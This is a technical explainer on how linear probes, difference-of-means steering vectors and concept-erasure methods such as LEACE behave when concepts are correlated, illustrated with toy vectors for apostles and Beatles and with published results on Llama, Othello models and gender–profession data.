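Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require retraining models on altered data. The relationship was also weaker in the newer OLMo model. Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 for co-occurrence and 0.57 for the frequency of the object alone. They measured faithfulness rather than causality and counted over whole documents, so the two results don't directly conflict, but together they suggest that co-occurrence is one influence among several.

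The thresholds are averages over a relation, and individual people can differ a lot. Merullo and colleagues trained a model to estimate how often a name occurs in the training data from how well the linear maps perform on it. For Princess Diana, it estimated 5,826 occurrences when given the measurements for Prince William as her son, and 131 when given those for Prince Harry. The true count was 27,094. The same linear map evidently fits the two brothers to different degrees.

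On this evidence, the link between John Lennon and the Beatles is a good candidate for a linear map because the two names appear together very often, while the religion of a minor official is a poor candidate. Merullo and colleagues did not test names or religions, so it is unknown whether the thresholds hold for these relations.

### Names with several bearers

All of these maps start from a name, which several people may share. In 2020 Vered Shwartz, Rachel Rudinger and Oyvind Tafjord found that language models associate given names with famous people who have them. Models tended to continue "Donald" with "Trump", and what they wrote about an unspecified Donald differed from what they wrote about people with other names.

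Even a full name doesn't always pick out the right person. When Rohweder and colleagues used their neutral prompt on Barry Sobel, whom the dataset lists as an actor, the top five words included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel much better. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top result was the beginning of "whistleblower", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for that kind of work. In general, the last few tokens of a name seemed to determine which person the model represented.

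Such mix-ups make the occupation score harder to interpret. If the model treats Barry Sobel as a rabbi, a linear map that outputs "rabbi" gives the wrong occupation even though it accurately reflects how the model represents him. Rohweder and colleagues recommend checking which person a model associates with each name before blaming a wrong answer on the linear map.

### Historical figures and word vectors

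Dates and places allow finer tests than religions, because a probe's prediction can be close without being exact. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes on Llama 2's activations at the last token of a name. Their datasets included 37,539 historical figures and 39,585 places around the world. They scored the probes by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. Probes for year of death reached 0.79 to 0.84, and probes for latitude and longitude reached 0.88 to 0.91. They took this as evidence that the model had learned more than superficial statistics about words.

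Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same kind of probe on static word embeddings such as GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to appear near. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an $R^2$ of 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death and 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates. These vectors can't distinguish two people with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried fixed vectors learned for individual Wikipedia articles. They reached 0.80 for year of death, about the same as Llama 2 7B's 0.82 on the same people, and 0.79 for places, compared with Llama's 0.89 to 0.90.

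Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison favors the article vectors in one respect, because they are already matched to the right person, while Llama has to identify the person from the name. Averaging the word vectors from the same source gave only 0.65 for year of death. So a large part of what Llama adds to word statistics, at least for people, may be the ability to identify which person a name refers to.

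Despite its high scores, the original probe also seems to sort people into broad eras rather than date them precisely. Knowing only a person's century is enough for an $R^2$ that rounds to 1.00, because the figures span nearly 2,800 years. Within a century, Llama's predictions had a correlation of just 0.12 with the true years. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a person's century could predict linearly, a new probe on what remained had a correlation of only 0.13.

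Llama did do better than the static vectors on periods missing from the probe's training data. Barenholtz split the historical figures into five blocks by year of death and tested each block with a probe trained on the other four. Llama's $R^2$ fell to 0.19, but the static vectors all scored below zero, which is worse than guessing the average year. For places, no representation passed the equivalent test, which left out whole continents.

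This affects how to interpret a linear direction, but it isn't evidence against such directions, since the static vectors have linear structure too. A probe that separates Buddhists from Christians might detect religion or names that appear near words like "monastery" and "Kyoto". Barenholtz did not test religions or professions, but the same comparison would be easy to run, and without it a probe's success doesn't show which of the two it detects.

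### "Black" and "mine" in Othello

If Llama 2 represents eras, "year of death" is a slightly wrong description of the feature. In a model trained on Othello, a wrong description made a linear feature look nonlinear. *Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. Nonlinear probes recovered the position of the discs from its activations with high accuracy, but linear probes did poorly, which looked like evidence against linear representation.

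In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) then used linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours", and the probes became almost perfectly accurate. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so the useful distinction is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's.

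A linear probe struggles with color because recovering it takes a multiplication, which a dot product can't do. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when $m \times t = 1$. If the activation stores $m$ and $t$ along two directions, then black discs appear at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and white discs at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Each pair sits at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates black from white, even though the activation contains all the information about color.

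Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's moves by adding vectors along the "mine" and "yours" directions, so the probe is unlikely to have found an accidental pattern. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard later trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy without labeled positions.

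A poor result for "is a Buddhist" could have a similar cause. For example, a model might represent whether a person shares the religion of the people around them, and combine that with the setting to infer the person's religion.

### An argument from the transformer's design

The experiments so far show that some features are linear, but don't explain why. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the design of transformers makes this linearity necessary. Their premises are that layers add their outputs to the residual stream, that the same weights apply at every position, and that the model reads the stream through linear maps both when attention copies information from one token to another and when the last layer scores the next token.

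The theorem also requires that the feature occur in more than one context and that some linear readout recover it in every context. If $h(c)$ is the activation in context $c$, the second condition means that there is a vector $w$ for which $w \cdot h(c)$ depends only on the feature's value. Activations from two contexts with the same value therefore have the same dot product with $w$ and can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. Saurez and colleagues conclude that all the information about the feature lies in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. They argue that this subspace needs at most $K - 1$ dimensions for a feature with $K$ values, which is one for "is a Buddhist" and two for a choice among three religions.

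The argument is valid, but its second condition already assumes most of the conclusion. A vector that recovers the feature in every context is a reading direction, so the theorem shows that linearly decodable features can be linearly decoded in a consistent way, but not which features those are. MLPs are nonlinear, and so is the part of attention that determines how much weight each token gets. A model can use a feature in these components without ever making it linearly decodable, and Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not extend to features used to direct attention.

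One of their experiments further supports the idea that linear readouts encourage linear features. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, but replaced the usual linear output layer with a nonlinear network. The model answered about 95% of new problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20% right. In some runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle anyway, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded. So a network with a nonlinear output doesn't need linear features, though it sometimes learns them.

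Saurez and colleagues also claim that a word's own activation supplies the direction for its concept, so one can find "France" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower by using the activation for the word "France". This doesn't follow from the theorem, because that activation also contains other information about France, such as its being a country. In practice they subtract the average over all the classes in a task, which removes what the classes share.

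The eight classification tasks used to test the method covered animals, countries, languages, emotions, fruits, companies, lines by cartoon characters and quotations from authors. Each task had four to six classes, and the descriptions never named the class. In Llama 3 8B, with no training, accuracy ranged from 52% for emotions to 89% for languages. Matching quotations to authors is one of the tasks closest to facts about people. Accuracy on it was 63%, compared with 17% for guessing among the six authors and 69% for choosing the author whose name the model assigned the highest probability as the next text. In GPT-2 small, the method's accuracy on this task was 20%, barely above chance. The method's results are all for the best of each model's many attention heads, so they are somewhat optimistic. None of the tasks involved religions or professions.

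Two tasks shared the word "Apple", which is both a fruit and a company. When Saurez and colleagues merged the tasks, accuracy was 69% with a single "Apple" direction for both meanings and 65.7% with separate directions for "Fruit apple" and "Company Apple". They conclude that the word's activation contains both meanings at once. The 65.7% figure is more relevant to "Paul", because with a single direction the classifier doesn't have to distinguish the two meanings.

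## How an apostles direction and a Beatles direction overlap

No one seems to have published a measurement of the angle between an apostles direction and a Beatles direction in any language model, so this example uses invented vectors that are simple enough to work through by hand. Even with vectors this simple, the measured angle depends heavily on which names the researcher compares, and not only on how the model stores them.

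### Six names

The apostles Peter, Andrew, John and Paul and the Beatles John, Paul, George and Ringo share two names, so there are six distinct names in all. (Paul was not one of the Twelve, but Christian tradition counts him as an apostle.) Suppose a model adds a vector $A$ at the name of every apostle and a vector $B$ at the name of every Beatle, where $A$ and $B$ are orthogonal unit vectors. If the activations contain nothing else, the activation is $A$ at Peter and Andrew, $B$ at George and Ringo, and $A + B$ at John and Paul.

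The mean of the four apostles is $A + \tfrac12 B$, because half of them are also Beatles. The only names left to compare them with are George and Ringo, whose mean is $B$. The difference-of-means direction for apostles is therefore

$$\left(A + \tfrac12 B\right) - B = A - \tfrac12 B$$

and by the same steps the direction for Beatles is $B - \tfrac12 A$. The dot product of these two vectors is −1 and each has a squared length of 1.25, so their cosine is −0.8. A researcher who stopped here would conclude that the model treats apostles and Beatles as near opposites. In fact it stores them at right angles, and half of each group belongs to the other.

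The negative cosine arises because everyone in this set who is not an apostle is a Beatle, so subtracting the non-apostles means subtracting Beatles. In general, the apostles direction comes out as $A + (p - q)B$, where $p$ is the share of apostles who are Beatles and $q$ is the share of non-apostles who are. For the six names, $p$ is ½ and $q$ is 1. Adding names that belong to neither group, which have an activation of zero in this example, lowers $q$ and leaves $p$ alone:

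| Names compared | Apostles direction | Beatles direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six | $A - 0.5B$ | $B - 0.5A$ | −0.80 |
| The six and 2 others | $A$ | $B$ | 0 |
| The six and 4 others | $A + 0.17B$ | $B + 0.17A$ | +0.32 |
| The six and 100 others | $A + 0.48B$ | $B + 0.48A$ | +0.78 |

The model is the same in every row. The method recovers $A$ and $B$ exactly only with two other names, when apostles and non-apostles are equally likely to be Beatles. Adding more names to the comparison set after that makes the estimate worse, because in a large set an apostle's name is far more likely than average to also be a Beatle's name.

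Real activations also contain whatever distinguishes one name from another. Suppose each of the six names adds its own unit vector, orthogonal to everything else. The dot product of the two directions becomes −1.375 and their squared lengths become 2, so the cosine is about −0.69. These individual vectors average out when each group has many members, but six names are too few for that. Even if the model had no $A$ or $B$ at all, the difference of means would still sort all six names correctly, and the two directions would have a cosine of −0.5. Testing the directions on names that were not used to compute them would reveal that they don't generalize.

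### Comparison sets in real models

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) saw a similar dependence in networks that classify images of colored shapes. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish images that show a concept from comparison images, and used the classifier's weights as the concept's vector. When every combination of color and shape was equally common, the cosine between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" was not positive. When triangles were the only red shapes, it was slightly positive. When red and triangle occurred only together, it was almost as high as the cosine between two vectors for the same concept.

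Each network's comparison images resembled its training images, so the experiment changed the network and the comparison images together. It can't show how much of the overlap came from the network and how much from the choice of images.

Nicolson and colleagues also found that concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue, often had vectors with a negative cosine. They suggest that the network has learned that a red shape isn't blue. That may be so, but the way the vectors are calculated can produce a negative cosine on its own. If a network stored red, green and blue along three orthogonal directions, and each color were equally common, then red minus the average of the other two would have a cosine of −0.5 with the equivalent vector for blue. Subtracting the overall mean from three orthogonal vectors would also produce the triangle of religions in the second section, which has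 the same angles.

More than one vector may classify a concept well. For each of 32 concepts, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compared a vector learned from one collection of photographs with a vector learned from another. The two vectors were generally not very similar, although both predicted the concept well.

A badly chosen set also affects steering. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an "age" direction for an image generator, computed from prompts in which the old people were mostly men and the young people were women. Moving along this direction changed the pictured person's apparent gender as well as their age.

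Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured the damage in a language model. For each of ten concepts, they computed a steering vector by subtracting the average activation over all the concepts from the mean activation of that concept's examples. They used one version of the data with the topics in their natural proportions and another with about 90% of the examples from a single cluster of topics. With the skewed data, the steering vector's cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849, and the steering score, which combines concept strength, fluency and relevance, fell by 46%. Removing the topic direction from the vector restored the score to its original level, so the topic was very likely the cause.

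### When the model's own vectors overlap

So far $A$ and $B$ have been orthogonal, and every overlap has come from the comparison. Now suppose the model itself stores the two features along overlapping directions, $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0.6, 0.8)$, the same numbers as $u$ and $v$ in the first section. John's activation is then $A + B = (1.6, 0.8)$.

| Names | Activation | Dot product with $A$ | Dot product with (1, −0.75) |
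|---|---|---|---|
| Peter, Andrew | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| John, Paul | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 |
| George, Ringo | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |

John and Peter are both apostles, but the dot product with $A$ is 1.6 for John and 1 for Peter. The extra 0.6 is interference from $B$, and George and Ringo also get 0.6, though they aren't apostles. The dot product with (1, −0.75) is correct for every name, giving 1 for apostles and 0 for the others.

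Because this reading direction has to be perpendicular to $B$, the best way to read "apostle" depends on the direction in which the model stores "Beatle". A model with the same $A$ but a different $B$ would have the same writing direction for apostles but a different reading direction.

The corresponding reading vector for Beatles is (0, 1.25), which gives 1 on $B$ and 0 on $A$. Its cosine with the reading vector for apostles is −0.6, while the cosine between the writing directions is +0.6. With two features in two dimensions, the sign always flips. So even when the comparison set is not a problem, a reported angle means little unless the researcher says whether it is between reading or writing directions.

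Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained this distinction for brain recordings before it was applied to language models. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, they call the writing direction a "pattern" and the reading direction a "filter". In their simplest example, one sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with the patient's heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second sensor from the first, which gives weights of (1, −1). The two weights are equally large, although the second sensor picks up none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

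They also show that multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the data, which records how the coordinates vary together, converts it into a pattern. This turns (1, −0.75) into a multiple of $A$ when the data are the six names and two others, but into a multiple of $A - \tfrac12 B$, the difference of means again, when the data are the six names alone. Whether the conversion recovers $A$ therefore depends on the comparison set.

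### Logistic regression and the difference of means

As the first section showed, a trained probe tends to find the reading direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how Meta's LLaMA 2 models represent true and false statements. Probes are usually trained with logistic regression. When a flat boundary can separate two groups perfectly, logistic regression moves toward the boundary with the widest gap on either side. A second feature that varies within each group tilts this boundary.

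The eight-name version of the example shows the tilt. The apostles' activations are at (1, 0) and (1.6, 0.8), and the others are at (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The two points in each group differ by $B$, so the widest gap between the groups runs parallel to $B$, and the vector perpendicular to it is (1, −0.75), up to scale. The gap is 0.8 along this vector but only 0.4 along $A$, because interference pushes Ringo closer to Peter. The difference of means is $A$, the direction the model writes, but $A$ is a worse classifier than the tilted vector.

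In this example, the widest-gap direction is also less sensitive to the choice of names. It is $(1, -0.75)$ for six, eight and ten names, while the difference of means changes from $(0.7, -0.4)$ to $(1, 0)$ to $(1.1, 0.13)$. This stability depends on how tidy the data is. If $A$ and $B$ are orthogonal and each of the six names has its own vector, the widest-gap direction for apostles includes $-\tfrac14 B$, compared with $-\tfrac12 B$ in the difference of means. So a trained probe can reduce the effect of a bad comparison set without removing it. Regression, projection and whitening can correct for correlated features more deliberately, but they have drawbacks, which the next section covers.

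The two methods sometimes give almost the same vector. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them in a Llama model and a Qwen model. For compassion, the average cosine similarity between their vectors was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

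The length of the probe's training may matter too. According to Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, the first training step moves a classifier that starts near zero roughly along the difference of means, and later steps can move it far from that direction. Stopping training early could therefore misleadingly suggest that the two directions agree.

### Which direction to steer with

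Suppose a researcher wants to make the model treat Ringo as an apostle without making him any less of a Beatle. Adding $A$ to Ringo's activation gives (1.6, 0.8), the same as John's, so the apostle and Beatle values are both 1. The researcher could instead add (0.64, −0.48), the multiple of the apostles' reading vector that raises the apostle value by 1. This takes Ringo to (1.24, 0.32), where the apostle value is also 1 but the Beatle value has dropped from 1 to 0.4. If later layers read the features this way, the writing direction $A$ is the one to steer with.

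The difference of means from the six names has a similar side effect even when $A$ and $B$ are orthogonal. It equals $A - \tfrac12 B$, so adding it to Ringo's representation halves its Beatles component, $B$.

Marks and Tegmark tested both kinds of direction on truth. They computed directions from statements about which country a city is in, then tried them on statements about what Spanish words mean. The prompt gave two of the Spanish statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to judge. The researchers added the direction at a few positions in the third statement if that statement was false, and subtracted it if the statement was true. A score of 0 means the intervention had no effect. A score of 1 means the model became as confident that false statements were true as it normally is about true ones, or the reverse.

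| Model | Direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | Logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | Difference of means | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so the large gap between them in the 13B model is hard to explain by one probe having learned more about truth. The gap was small in the 70B model.

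The choice of comparison statements also affected these results. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated both in the true statement "Paris is in France" and in the false statement "Paris is not in France". Adding negated statements to the data should therefore keep the association from tracking truth, and in the 13B model it raised the scores for the difference of means to 0.85 and 0.97. But when Marks and Tegmark tried a similar balance by adding statements that x is smaller than y to a set of statements that x is larger than y, the 13B scores fell from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. They do not have an explanation for the drop.

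A vector that steers well also may not represent what its name suggests. In the 13B model, a difference of means between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it was computed without any true or false statements. This may be because truth and likelihood are closely correlated for the Spanish statements.

Im and Li offer a proof that the difference of means is the optimal steering vector, meaning the shift that brings negative examples closest to their positive counterparts in average squared distance. The mean always minimizes average squared distance, so the theorem shows little about what the model will do after the shift. Their experiments are better evidence of that. They steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model toward seven behaviors, such as refusing requests, and tested it on multiple-choice questions. The difference of means beat the classifier's direction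 on all seven, by 8 to 44 percentage points.

The most careful comparison so far looks at the directions in between as well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used the formula

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each group and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is very large, $\Sigma$ hardly matters and the result is the difference of means. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the direction turns away from whatever varies within the groups, as the reading direction for apostles turns away from $B$. They tested 14 directions for truthfulness and 14 for sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, adjusting the strength of each so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

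The best probe was never the best steering direction. It scored an example with the concept higher than one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, the best probe had 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. No direction between the two was clearly better than the difference of means.

Sentiment was less clear-cut. The best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27–56% better. Sadeghi and Becker had computed the directions from the ends of restaurant and shop reviews but steered on different prompts. When they used matching texts for probing and steering, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen, so part of the exception came from mismatched data.

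These results support using the difference of means for steering and a trained probe for detection, at least as a starting point. But the difference of means is not the writing direction when the data are correlated, and the model's true writing direction was not known in any of these studies. Their findings about which vectors work better fit the two-dimensional explanation but don't confirm it.

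### Paul in a gospel and Paul in a music review

The example gives each name one fixed activation, as if John were always both an apostle and a Beatle. That might be roughly right when a text opens with the bare name, but after several verses of a gospel, the model probably wouldn't add anything about the Beatles at "John".

GPT-2 small shows a hint of this. Neuronpedia lists a layer 3 SAE feature for names related to the Beatles, which raises the scores of "Lennon" and "McCartney". The feature is active on about one token in 8,000, probably too rarely to respond to every John and Paul.

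The layer matters as well as the text. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) lists the words that score highest when the activation at a subject is projected onto the vocabulary. For one subject, apparently a hockey player, the list for GPT-J at layer 13 included "Jr", "Archives" and "ice". By layer 17, "hockey" and "NHL" were near the top. A direction computed at an early layer may therefore miss attributes that the model adds later.

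Context can reverse the sign of the measured overlap. In the earlier example with orthogonal $A$ and $B$ and ten names, the cosine was +0.32. Now suppose John and Paul appear half the time in gospels, where they carry only $A$, and half the time in music reviews, where they carry only $B$. If the researcher still labels both names as apostles and Beatles in both contexts, the apostles direction becomes $0.75A - 0.08B$, the Beatles direction becomes $0.75B - 0.08A$, and their cosine is −0.22.

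Labels should therefore apply to the person in the passage, not to the name. This takes some care even within the gospels, where "John" is often John the Baptist rather than the apostle. Subtracting the mean activation at "Paul" in music reviews from the mean at "Paul" in writing about the apostle cancels whatever the name itself contributes. In the example, this leaves $A - B$, which distinguishes the two Pauls but can't separate "is an apostle" from "is not a Beatle". In a real model, the result would also contain the other differences between the two kinds of text.

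## What orthogonal decompositions do with correlated concepts

In the six-name example, the model adds $A$ at the apostles' names and $B$ at the Beatles' names, but the difference of means gives $A - \tfrac12 B$ and $B - \tfrac12 A$. In coordinates where $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 1)$, these estimates are $(1, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$. Each has a cosine of 0.89 with the direction it estimates, and their cosine with each other is −0.8 instead of 0. Several standard methods try to correct the estimates by making them orthogonal, but they give different answers because a plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes.

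### Making two directions orthogonal

Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization keeps the first vector as it is and subtracts from the second whatever lies along the first. If the apostles' vector comes first, the Beatles' vector becomes

$$(-0.5, 1) + 0.8\,(1, -0.5) = (0.3, 0.6)$$

which points along (1, 2). Its cosine with $B$ is 0.89, so it is no closer than the original estimate. The error has only changed sign. The old Beatles direction gave Peter a negative value and the new one gives him a positive value, when the right value is zero.

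The result also depends on the order of the vectors. If the Beatles' vector comes first, it stays at $(-0.5, 1)$ and the apostles' vector moves to a multiple of $(2, 1)$. The two orders therefore give different apostles directions from the same data, with a cosine of only 0.6 between them.

Gram-Schmidt works if the first estimate is exact and the true directions are orthogonal, because any overlap is then an error in the second estimate. If the model's directions overlap, the method removes part of the second concept's true direction. Suppose $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0.6, 0.8)$, as in the earlier example of interference, and a researcher knows both exactly. Gram-Schmidt leaves $A$ unchanged and turns $B$ into $(0, 0.8)$, which points along the reading direction for Beatles, so the researcher ends up with a writing direction for one concept and a reading direction for the other.

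Principal component analysis (PCA) finds, without using labels, the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. For the six names, the first component is (1, −1), or "apostle minus Beatle", and accounts for 75% of the variance. It puts Peter at one end, George at the other and John in the middle. The second is (1, 1), or "apostle plus Beatle", and separates John and Paul from the other four. Neither component is one of the two concepts. Adding two names from outside both groups makes the concepts uncorrelated, and the activations then vary equally in every direction, so the components are arbitrary. Adding four such names instead of two makes "apostle plus Beatle" the first component.

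Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found contrasts of this kind in real word vectors. They used groups of words that form a hierarchy. For example, organisms divide into plants and animals, and animals divide into birds and fish. The first principal component was roughly the same for every word. The second was positive for one main branch and negative for the other, and the next ones separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. PCA therefore recovered the hierarchy from coarse to fine as a series of differences between branches, but it did not produce a direction for "is an animal" or "is a bird".

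Symmetric orthogonalization avoids the problem of order by finding the two perpendicular unit vectors that are jointly closest to both estimates. The estimates for the six names are 143° apart, so the method turns each about 27° toward the other, which recovers $A$ and $B$ exactly. This works only because the two estimates happen to be wrong by the same amount and $A$ and $B$ happen to be orthogonal. Without Andrew, the estimates would be $(1, -0.33)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$, and after scaling them to the same length, the method would miss both directions by about 4°. If $A$ and $B$ were 53° apart, as $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ are, the method couldn't recover both because it always returns perpendicular vectors.

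The table gives the cosines of each method's directions with the true $A$ and the true $B$, in that order, using difference-of-means estimates from the six names. The last row shows regression, which does not force the directions to be orthogonal.

| Method | $A$ and $B$ orthogonal | $A$ and $B$ 53° apart |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Gram-Schmidt, apostles first | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.87, 0.99 |
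| Gram-Schmidt, Beatles first | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.99, 0.87 |
| Symmetric orthogonalization | 1, 1 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Regression on both labels | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

### Regression on both labels

The difference of means is equivalent to a regression that leaves out a variable. Regressing the activations on the apostle label alone gives $A + (p - q)B$, the formula from the last section. Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias. The cure is to include the other label:

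$$x \approx c + y_A\,\alpha + y_B\,\beta$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $y_A$ is 1 for apostles and 0 for others, and $y_B$ is 1 for Beatles and 0 for others. Least squares finds the vectors $c$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that fit best. For the six names, it gives $\alpha = A$ and $\beta = B$, whatever the angle between $A$ and $B$.

The regression can recover both $A$ and $B$ only if the labels vary separately. Here that depends on John and Paul, the shared names that cause the trouble for the difference of means. Without them, every name would belong to exactly one group, so $y_A + y_B$ would always be 1, and the regression could recover only the difference $A - B$.

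The researcher also has to think of every relevant label. Suppose the model adds a third vector, $M$, for musicians. All four Beatles are musicians and Peter and Andrew are not, so $\beta$ equals $B + M$. Adding a musician label wouldn't help with these six names, because it would be identical to the Beatle label. The researcher would need musicians who weren't Beatles, such as Mick Jagger.

When two labels are nearly identical, the regression still works in principle but needs far more data. If their correlation is $r$, noise in the activations gives each estimated vector $1/(1 - r^2)$ times the variance it would have with uncorrelated labels. The factor is 1.3 for the six names, where $r = -0.5$, but about 10 when $r = 0.95$. Regression also assumes that the features' contributions add together. A model might add something extra for people who belong to both groups, but this could not be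 detected from the six names, because they include only three kinds of name and the regression already fits three vectors.

### Erasing "apostle"

Researchers sometimes want to remove a concept from the activations, either to stop a classifier from using it or to see how the model behaves without it. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out how to do this with the smallest possible change. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, replaces each activation $x$ with

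$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. $W$ is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. $P$ keeps only the part of the whitened activation that lies along the concept, which for a yes-or-no concept means along the whitened difference of means. The method therefore centers and whitens the activation, isolates the part related to the concept, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it.

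After this edit, the examples with the concept have the same mean as those without it. Belrose and colleagues prove that the means are equal if and only if no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. The proof covers every convex loss, including the one that logistic regression uses. Of all the edits of the form $Px + b$ that make the means equal, theirs changes the activations least in average squared distance.

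For the six names, with $A$ and $B$ orthogonal, the formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \left(x_1 - \tfrac23\right)\left(1, -\tfrac12\right)$$

| Names | Before erasing "apostle" | After |
|---|---|---|
| Peter, Andrew | (1, 0) | (2/3, 1/6) |
| John, Paul | (1, 1) | (2/3, 7/6) |
| George, Ringo | (0, 1) | (2/3, 2/3) |

The apostle coordinate is now the same for everyone, as intended. But the Beatle coordinates have changed from 0, 1 and 1 to 1/6, 7/6 and 2/3, even though the model stored the two features at right angles. This change was unavoidable because the average Beatle coordinate was ½ for apostles and 1 for the others before erasure, so a classifier could have used it to guess who was an apostle. With two extra names from outside both groups, the concepts would be uncorrelated and the edit would leave the Beatle coordinates unchanged.

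A more familiar method than LEACE is to project the activations onto the line or plane perpendicular to the difference of means. Both methods move each name along $(1, -\tfrac12)$, but with LEACE the distance depends only on the first coordinate. In this example, the average squared change is 0.28 for LEACE and 0.31 for the perpendicular projection.

The information about apostles is still there in a different form. George and Ringo are at 2/3, while every apostle is at 1/6 or 7/6, so a nonlinear classifier could pick out the apostles perfectly by checking whether the value is far from 2/3. Among the Beatles alone, a linear classifier could do it too, because John and Paul are both at 7/6.

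*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves that this kind of problem is unavoidable. Suppose a data owner wants to share representations that are useful for a task but hide a sensitive attribute correlated with it. If linear erasure hides the attribute across the whole dataset, it must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute linearly readable among examples with the same task label. Here the task would be to recognize Beatles, and the sensitive attribute would be "apostle".

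Their alternative removes the difference between apostles and others within each task group. Among the Beatles, that difference is $A$, so the Beatle coordinates stay at 0, 1 and 1, and John becomes indistinguishable from George. A classifier can still label Peter an apostle, because he isn't a Beatle and all the non-Beatles on the list are apostles. But anyone who knew the Beatle label could infer that without the activations.

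Another method, SPLINCE, hides the attribute across the whole dataset while preserving the representation's covariance with the task label. On the six names, LEACE shrinks the average gap between Beatles and others on the Beatle coordinate from 1 to 3/4. SPLINCE would keep that gap at 1, but would leave John and George 2/3 apart on the same coordinate, compared with 1/2 after LEACE.

He and colleagues tested LEACE on four image models with 85 pairs of face attributes, and the hidden attribute remained detectable within task groups in all four. They also tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to diagnose a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The group-by-group method recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy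 that linear classifiers had lost after LEACE, without making the tube much easier to detect.

### Gender and professions

Gender and profession are a practical example of correlated concepts, because some professions have many more women than others. Belrose and colleagues tested erasure on short biographies labeled with a gender and a profession. They represented each biography by a vector from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, and trained a linear classifier to predict the profession. For each profession, they measured the difference in how often the classifier correctly recognized women and men, such as female and male nurses. The gap in the table is the root mean square of this difference over all professions.

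| | Accuracy on professions | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender erased | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender erased, then a new classifier trained | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasing gender lowered accuracy by two percentage points and cut the gap by more than half. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. So at least for this classifier, removing a correlated concept left most of the information about professions intact.

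However, training a new classifier on the edited vectors brought back much of the gap. This may be because LEACE equalizes the averages for men and women over all the biographies, but not among nurses or among surgeons. A new classifier can pick up differences within a profession, just as a classifier could still separate John from George in the example with six names.

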